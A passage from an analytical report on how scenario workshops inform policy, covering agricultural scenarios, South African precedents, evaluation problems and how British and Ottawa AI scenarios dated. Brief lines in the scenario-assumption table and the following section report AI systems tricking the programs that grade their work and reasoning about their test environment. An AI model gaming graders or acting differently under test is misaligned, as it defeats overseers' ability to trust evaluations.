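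CCAFS lists eight national plans that recommendations from the scenarios were "informing", though it speaks of seven countries on the same page. They are in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Colombia, Ghana, Honduras, Tanzania and Uganda. "Informing" can mean anything from a changed budget to a report that an official has read. The programme gives more detail for some countries than for others:

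| Country | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | The agriculture ministry's climate plan for 2014–2018 includes the development and use of scenarios | CCAFS, quoting the plan |
| Tanzania | The third draft of a national environmental policy contained improvements based on scenarios | The website of a 2015 climate conference |
| Honduras | Officials were looking into a climate strategy for farming developed with scenarios | The same website |
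| Mali, Koutiala District | No change in policy | Researchers, some of them from the programme |

Cambodia is the clearest case, because CCAFS's *Future scenario development now part of Cambodia's Action Plan for Agriculture* quotes the wording of the plan. The quoted passage commits the ministry to developing and using scenarios together with land-use models. This shows that the plan included the method, but not that scenarios had changed what farmers would receive. CCAFS also says that the scenarios guided the plan's priorities, but checking this would require comparing the drafts from before and after the workshops. The United Nations' food and environment agencies also worked on the plan, according to a post on the website of the food policy institute IFPRI. That post came from CCAFS, so it does not independently confirm the claim about the plan's priorities.

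The entries for Tanzania and Honduras describe work in progress. At the 2015 conference Our Common Future Under Climate Change, Tanzania was reported to be still drafting its policy. An official from Ecuador's agriculture ministry said there that the worst-case scenarios were the most useful, because they made participants examine the whole policy concretely. The fishery experiment also suggested that worst-case scenarios are useful.

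The most thorough evaluation comes from a district in Mali, where researchers adapted the West African scenarios to local farming. For *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, Totin, Butler and colleagues interviewed 26 participants a year after the workshop. Participants reported that they had learned from one another and made new contacts, but their understanding of how the food system worked had improved only a little. A few had changed their own behaviour, but there was no sign of policy change. These findings are more believable because some of the researchers worked for the programme and would have had reason to welcome a better result.

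Totin and colleagues conclude that a single scenario exercise is unlikely to be enough, and that such workshops need participants who connect the district to national policymaking. A district meeting had little power to rewrite a national plan, but in Cambodia the ministry responsible for the plan was a partner.

### Global Governance Futures

Researchers have found less to report about Global Governance Futures, a programme that the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute ran in the 2010s. Young professionals from countries including Germany, the United States, China, Japan and India met several times in different capitals and wrote scenarios about the next ten years or so, on subjects that included internet and data governance.

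Of the precedents for an international AI workshop, this one has the most similar mix of countries and subjects. Nobody seems to have traced a government decision to it. The participants were too early in their careers to make policy, so any effect would have to come later, as it did when Manuel and Mboweni took office. An evaluator could look for such effects by asking former participants what they used from the process in their later jobs. The evaluator could also compare the scenarios from the earlier rounds with events, since their target years have passed, but an accurate scenario may have influenced nobody.

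### Conditions that recur

Four conditions appear repeatedly where participants or researchers report an effect on policy.

Participants with authority need not hold office at the time of the workshop. Global Business Network recommends people who are influential in their own communities and open to other views. The Mont Fleur participants could brief their parties' leaders and, within a few years, could make policy themselves.

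Kahane considers good timing the most important condition, and defines it as public leaders being ready to talk about the future together.

Marieke Veeger of CCAFS, who worked on the Honduran scenarios, advises organisers to find a plan that the government will carry out whether or not there is a workshop. South Africa's constitutional talks and Cambodia's farm plan both gave organisers a pending decision to work with, but the district in Mali did not.

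The Mont Fleur team met three times, with months between workshops for research and consultation, and then held more than 50 briefings. Repeated meetings alone are not enough, since the Destino Colombia team also met three times but had less effect.

Kahane adds that scenario work should stay separate from formal negotiations, which is in tension with the need for a decision. The Mont Fleur team handled this tension by discussing the future informally while the parties negotiated elsewhere, and some people were close to both the discussions and the negotiations.

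### The problem with chosen successes

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and workshops that achieve little are rarely written up. When the timing was good, it is also hard to tell how much the scenarios contributed, because leaders who are ready to talk about the future are more likely to reach an agreement without them.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, and scenario workshops have no effect on any of them. In 40 conflicts the leaders are ready to talk, and 60% of these end in a settlement. In the other 60, only 10% do. Organisers choose mostly the promising cases:

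| | Conflicts with a workshop | Settled | Conflicts without a workshop | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders ready to talk | 30 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Leaders not ready | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **19 (48%)** | **60** | **11 (18%)** |

Even if workshops achieved nothing, conflicts with a workshop could end in a settlement more than twice as often as those without one. This could happen if workshops were held mostly where leaders were willing, and 60% of conflicts with willing leaders ended in a settlement with or without a workshop. The difference would disappear if similar conflicts were compared, but nobody can make that comparison with only South Africa and Colombia to study.

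Evaluators could learn more from programmes that run workshops in many places if they followed every workshop, not just the successful ones. A ministry could also write down its preferred policy before a workshop and keep each later draft. If a passage changed, officials could record whether the scenario, new data or pressure from another ministry was the reason. At Mont Fleur, such a record might have shown whether the Icarus scenario or the minister's slides did more to change the ANC's position.

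### How AI talks compare

American and Chinese experts already meet repeatedly through Brookings and Tsinghua. Many are former officials or advise their governments, so they have some authority, and some may hold office again. The two governments also still have to decide how their channel for AI incidents will work. Scenarios could also inform Britain's planned Manchester Compact in 2027, if they are ready before officials have fixed the text.

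It is harder to judge whether leaders are ready, given Trump's opposition to global rules. AI talks also leave out important parties, as Mont Fleur left out Inkatha. A workshop only for governments would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and a meeting of Americans and Chinese would exclude everyone else affected by those systems.

The greatest difference is in what happens if the parties don't agree. Le Roux wrote that South Africans would "either fly together or crash together". They were going to share one country, government and economy, so the Ostrich and Icarus scenarios threatened all of them. The United States and China can each hope to do well while the other does badly. The precedent therefore applies best to accidents that would harm both countries, and much less to which of them should lead.

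## Why results go out of date or go unused

The Mont Fleur team published its scenarios in 1992, before South Africa's parties had agreed on a new constitution. Organisers of AI workshops have often taken longer to publish, even though AI changes so quickly that their results go out of date sooner.

### From the workshop to the published report

The first British AI scenarios start from the models available in October 2023. GO-Science dated them January 2024 but did not publish them until April 2025, when their starting point was about 18 months old. It replaced them less than 14 months later, in June 2026. At the rate METR measured for models released since 2023, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows about eighteenfold in 18 months.

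GO-Science had warned that parts of the earlier set might soon become dated, and some of the evidence did. For example, GO-Science noted in that set that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in a row in the summer of 2023. But in the new set, it reported that ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users by mid-2024 and about 800 million by late 2025.

The report on the March 2025 Ottawa workshop appeared in 2026, at least nine months later. In it, Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that AGI or superintelligence could be as little as one to two years away. If they are right, a nine-month delay uses up three quarters of a one-year warning and more than a third of a two-year warning. The officials who attended could act on what they heard straight away, but other governments had to wait for the report.

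The Centre for Future Generations published its scenarios faster. It stopped adding content in April 2025, and the scenarios begin in mid-2025, so readers can already compare roughly their first year and a half with what happened.

### What the slow-progress scenarios assumed

Both sets include a future in which AI disappoints its investors, called "AI Disappoints" in the British set from 2023 and "Plateau" in CFG's. The table compares some of their assumptions with what had happened by late 2026.

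| Scenario | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for private AI companies more than tripled in 2025 |
| AI Disappoints | In 2030, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision | By 2026, AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks with little human help |
| Plateau | In late 2025, money for huge data centres becomes harder to find | The largest technology companies invested more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2023 |
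| Plateau | By the end of 2025, a European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders | American and Chinese companies still led in 2026 |
| Plateau | By mid-2026, software teams routinely use coding agents | Broadly correct |
| Plateau | AI systems often trick the programs that grade their work | Correct, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Plateau | By late 2026, progress has flattened further | Models were still improving quickly in November 2026 |

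These results rule out AI Disappoints as GO-Science wrote it. The scenario gives AI fewer abilities in 2030 than it already had in 2026, and companies are unlikely to lose abilities they have built into products. The results also rule out Plateau's account of 2025 and 2026. CFG was right that AI systems would cheat their graders, but wrong to expect this to help halt progress so soon.

Progress could still slow from now on. In Slow Burn, which replaced AI Disappoints in the British set of scenarios, it slows only after 2028, when AI is already much better than in 2026. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Slow Burn could also go out of date. It assumes AI will support scientific advances but struggle to produce new insights, so a series of important discoveries by AI systems working alone would rule it out.

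Other parts of AI Disappoints have lasted better. GO-Science expected many companies to get little from AI because their data and staff were not ready for it. In 2026, only about a quarter of British companies used AI, and in those companies less than a third of employees used it. A financial crash could still happen, and Slow Burn includes one in 2028.

By contrast, some problems that Britain's GO-Science expected only in its most advanced 2023 scenario have appeared years early. In that scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company claims shortly before 2030 to have built AGI. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, and evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. In June 2026, METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. By November, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week,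 although the models themselves didn't need that long.

The Ottawa scenario called AI Stall is harder to check, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota define it as a world in which AI is barely better than "today". That meant March 2025 to the workshop participants, but it means 2026 to readers of the report. Because its starting point moves, the scenario doesn't go out of date, but two officials who test a policy against it a year apart will be assuming different levels of AI.

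### When the links between factors change

A scenario set also contains assumptions about which developments go together. In 2023, the experts GO-Science consulted expected openly available models to catch up with the leaders if progress was slow, and a few companies to control access if progress was fast. Progress was fast, but open models still came closer to the leaders. The British estimate of June 2026 is that an open-weight model matches the best closed one after about three months.

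This matters because experts use such links to decide which combinations to discard. The 2023 team did keep one scenario with very capable, openly available AI, called "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but the 2026 team merged it into Take-Off, where access to the best models is limited. So none of the new scenarios combines continued or rapid progress with wide access, although the evidence now makes that combination easier to imagine. Because an update can remove a scenario just as it becomes more relevant, officials who adopt a new set should also look at what it left out.

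### What an outdated scenario does to a policy

The mistakes in the table don't show that the method failed, because scenarios are not forecasts and at most one of several contrasting futures can come true in full. An official who prepared for an AI bust in 2025 may also have learned something useful about the risk of relying on a start-up.

An outdated scenario can distort a government's choice of policy. In the earlier example of two countries, Country 1 chose transparency with a licensing trigger because that policy's largest regret was 2, compared with 5 for immediate licensing. The 5 came from the scenario in which progress slows. If Country 1 deleted that scenario, the largest regret for immediate licensing would fall to 1, making it the better choice. For Country 2, the two policies would still tie.

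Country 1 should score a new version of the scenario that starts from the AI of 2026, rather than delete the scenario, because progress could still slow. Licensing might do better in the new version because even a slow future would now contain powerful systems. Suppose licensing scored 6, transparency 7 and the trigger 8. Licensing and the trigger would then both have a largest regret of 2. A government that tested its policy in 2024 may therefore need to test it again, even if the policy has not changed.

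### How often scenarios reach decisions

Even up-to-date scenarios achieve nothing if officials ignore them. For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Robert Lempert and three colleagues from RAND and RAND Europe reviewed 52 publications that evaluated scenarios or typical ways of using them. They found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim. Researchers had hardly studied how far long-term analysis led to decisions that served long-term goals, so nobody could give a reliable success rate.

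The reviewers found only one study that measured the performance of whole organisations. In British water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But a profitable company can more easily afford a planning department, so the scenarios may not have caused the profits. The reviewers also found no thorough study that checked whether organisations chose more robust strategies after using scenarios. Lempert, a developer of robust decision making, had good reason to report such a study if one existed.

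The effects researchers found were mostly indirect. In a comparison of four scenario exercises on global environmental change, the main users were other researchers, who put the scenarios into their models. The exercises also helped frame public debate. Participants in other projects reported learning something or becoming better at discussing strategy. These benefits are real but might disappoint a minister who paid for help with a decision.

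The review by Lempert and colleagues describes several obstacles in government:

- **Divided responsibility.** Departments work separately, while a subject like the environment or AI concerns many of them. It is often unclear who the client is and who should act on the results.
- **Short-term pressure.** Scenarios can't make an institution plan ahead if its politicians and budgets reward quick results.
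- **Threats without a remedy.** Managers may reject a scenario if they see no workable response to it. This could easily happen with the Ottawa scenario in which nobody can control a superintelligence.
- **Different readings.** Researchers who observed a project at a Dutch planning institute found three contradictory interpretations of the same scenario axes. The team never settled the matter and published several studies that treated the axes differently.

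The last obstacle would probably be worse between countries, where the participants also work in different languages and have different interests.

*Scenario planning in public policy* (Volkery and Ribeiro, 2009) also examines how governments use scenarios, what effects the scenarios have and how institutions influence the results. Volkery and Ribeiro had overseen the review for the agency, so the two publications are not independent of each other.

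The European Environment Agency's three-year project *BLOSSOM* (2011) compared how far studies of the future supported environmental policy in 12 EU member states. It found several successful examples and growing attention to long-term methods. The Netherlands is one of the stronger cases. According to PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), Dutch officials use scenario studies for national water management and nature conservation, and several public bodies publish such studies regularly. PBL is one of those bodies, so it has an interest in presenting the practice as well established.

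The Dutch example suggests that permanent institutions help, but most public bodies don't have them. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that structured scenario planning is still largely limited to organisations that can support a dedicated team, and that public bodies do it infrequently. A ministry that holds one AI workshop with outside consultants may have nobody to update the scenarios or remind colleagues of the results when a new law comes up a year later.

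### "Used widely across government"

The Government Office for Science writes that the 2023 scenarios "have been used widely across government and are in regular demand", which helps to explain why the office worked on a second set. The foreword, summary and introduction all make some version of this claim, but none of them names a policy that a department changed because of the scenarios.

The health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning. This is good evidence of use, because officials rarely adapt material they plan to ignore, but it doesn't show that the department changed its spending, delayed a project or rewrote a rule. "Used" could mean anything from a team discussing the scenarios for an afternoon to a minister rejecting a policy because it failed in one of them.

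Some effects may be invisible to the public, because governments don't usually publish the policies they considered and dropped. Officials may also forget where an idea came from. The lack of named policies is therefore only weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect. Demand for workshops is not strong evidence of an effect either, since people also ask for events that are merely interesting. The office could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a short list of the policies that departments tested, the scenario in which each did badly, and what the department did about it.

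### Why evaluation is difficult

The clearest problem is the lack of a comparison group. A department that strengthens its cyberdefences after a workshop might have done so anyway because of a recent attack. Organisers rarely know what a similar department did without a workshop.

Vague aims make this worse. The Government Office for Science hopes for a stronger understanding of AI across government, more robust policy options and a government better able to "anticipate, regulate and leverage AI". These hopes are sensible, but almost any result would be consistent with them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and want to stimulate discussion, and any workshop that people discuss afterwards would meet that aim.

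Evaluators also rely heavily on participants' self-reports. In one study that Lempert and colleagues reviewed, people rated their own conversation skills before and after a scenario project, and the average rating rose. Participants may have improved, or they may have rated themselves higher because they wanted the time to have been worthwhile.

Finally, the people who write about a workshop often organised it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota work or worked for one of the Ottawa workshop's hosts, and the British office reports on the use of its own scenarios. They know the work best and may be honest, but they have little reason to look for departments that attended and changed nothing.

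### What organisers could record

A joint workshop needs measures that several governments can check. The organisers should choose these measures beforehand, because afterwards they could pick whichever one happened to improve.

| Measure | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions altered | The policy before the workshop, each later draft and the reason for every major change | Officials might have made the change anyway |
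| Shared definitions | Terms that at least two countries adopt in law or official guidance | Countries may use the same words but apply them differently |
| Agreed triggers | The indicator, its value, the scoring rule, the action and who does the measuring | A government may accept a trigger it expects never to reach |
| Response time | The time from the first alert to a reply from a foreign official who has authority to act | Teams may have learned the exercise and not how to handle a new crisis |

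To count the decisions a workshop altered, organisers need a list of all the policies that participants tested. Suppose participants test 12 drafts and officials later change three. If officials also change two of 12 similar drafts that nobody tested, the workshop may account for one change, and with such small numbers even that could be chance. A changed policy isn't necessarily better, so organisers should also record when a test gives officials a good reason to keep a policy. Otherwise, they will reward workshops for creating change.

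Definitions and triggers matter more for coordination between countries. It would help to record how each government defined a reportable AI incident before the workshop and a year later. If the governments then use the same definition, evaluators can check it against borderline cases. A trigger should count only if somebody has the duty and the legal power to act when the indicator reaches it. Otherwise, governments could announce many triggers that nobody has to act on.

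Response time is the easiest of the four to compare. Organisers could send a random half of the teams to a workshop and give all the teams a new simulated crisis six months later. If there were enough teams, and the trained ones typically reached a foreign counterpart in three hours while the others needed five, the workshop probably helped. The test should use the officials who would be on duty in a real crisis, including those who have joined since the workshop, because training that only works until people change jobs is of limited value to a government.

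Someone other than the organisers should collect the results. Lempert and colleagues discuss several proposals, including a credible watchdog that would monitor how a government responds to long-range forecasts. For a workshop between rivals, each side could name one evaluator and both could publish a joint record. The record could omit sensitive details and still show how many policies the participants had tested and how many the governments had changed.

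### How often to update a shared set

Frequent updates would keep scenarios closer to events, but governments also need a stable reference. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" so that departments plan consistently. If one department uses the 2023 scenarios and another uses the 2026 ones, they may disagree about a policy only because they assume different levels of AI capability.

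The British revision shows how an update can confuse readers. The office raised the bottom of the capability scale, so Open Frontier scores 1, while its predecessor, AI "Wild West", scored 3. A reader who compares the scores would wrongly conclude that the new scenario contains weaker AI, although its systems outperform experts in software engineering. The team described the main changes in an annex, but a department that had copied the old scores into its own documents would have to revise them.

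Updates also take time. A government that tests 20 policies against five scenarios has to make 100 judgements. If the organisers replaced all five scenarios every quarter, officials would have to make 400 judgements a year. Replacing only one scenario each quarter would reduce that to 80, although it may make the set less balanced.

Scenarios can last longer if they describe outcomes instead of products. In 2026, for example, the office asked what AI would be able to do better than people in 2030 and avoided tracking individual models. But broad outcomes make it harder to tell when a scenario has expired. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) explains that general scenarios save money because people can reuse them for many purposes, but they are less relevant to any particular question. A department that writes its own detailed version also has to update it whenever the general set changes.

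Governments that share a set of scenarios could keep its factors, definitions and scales fixed for two years and publish a short, dated summary of new evidence every three months. They could also agree in advance on what would make a scenario out of date. For instance, the slow-progress scenario might need rewriting if independent testers found that AI already had an ability the scenario assumed it would still lack in 2030. Without such a rule, a government that opposed regulation would have a reason to defend an outdated slow-progress scenario, while one that wanted strict limits might try to remove slow progress from the set altogether.

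During a negotiation, the delegations could all use the version of the scenarios that was current when the talks began and reopen it only if a scenario expired. Each policy test should be marked with the date of the scenarios it used, so that a delegation joining later can see which tests it needs to repeat.
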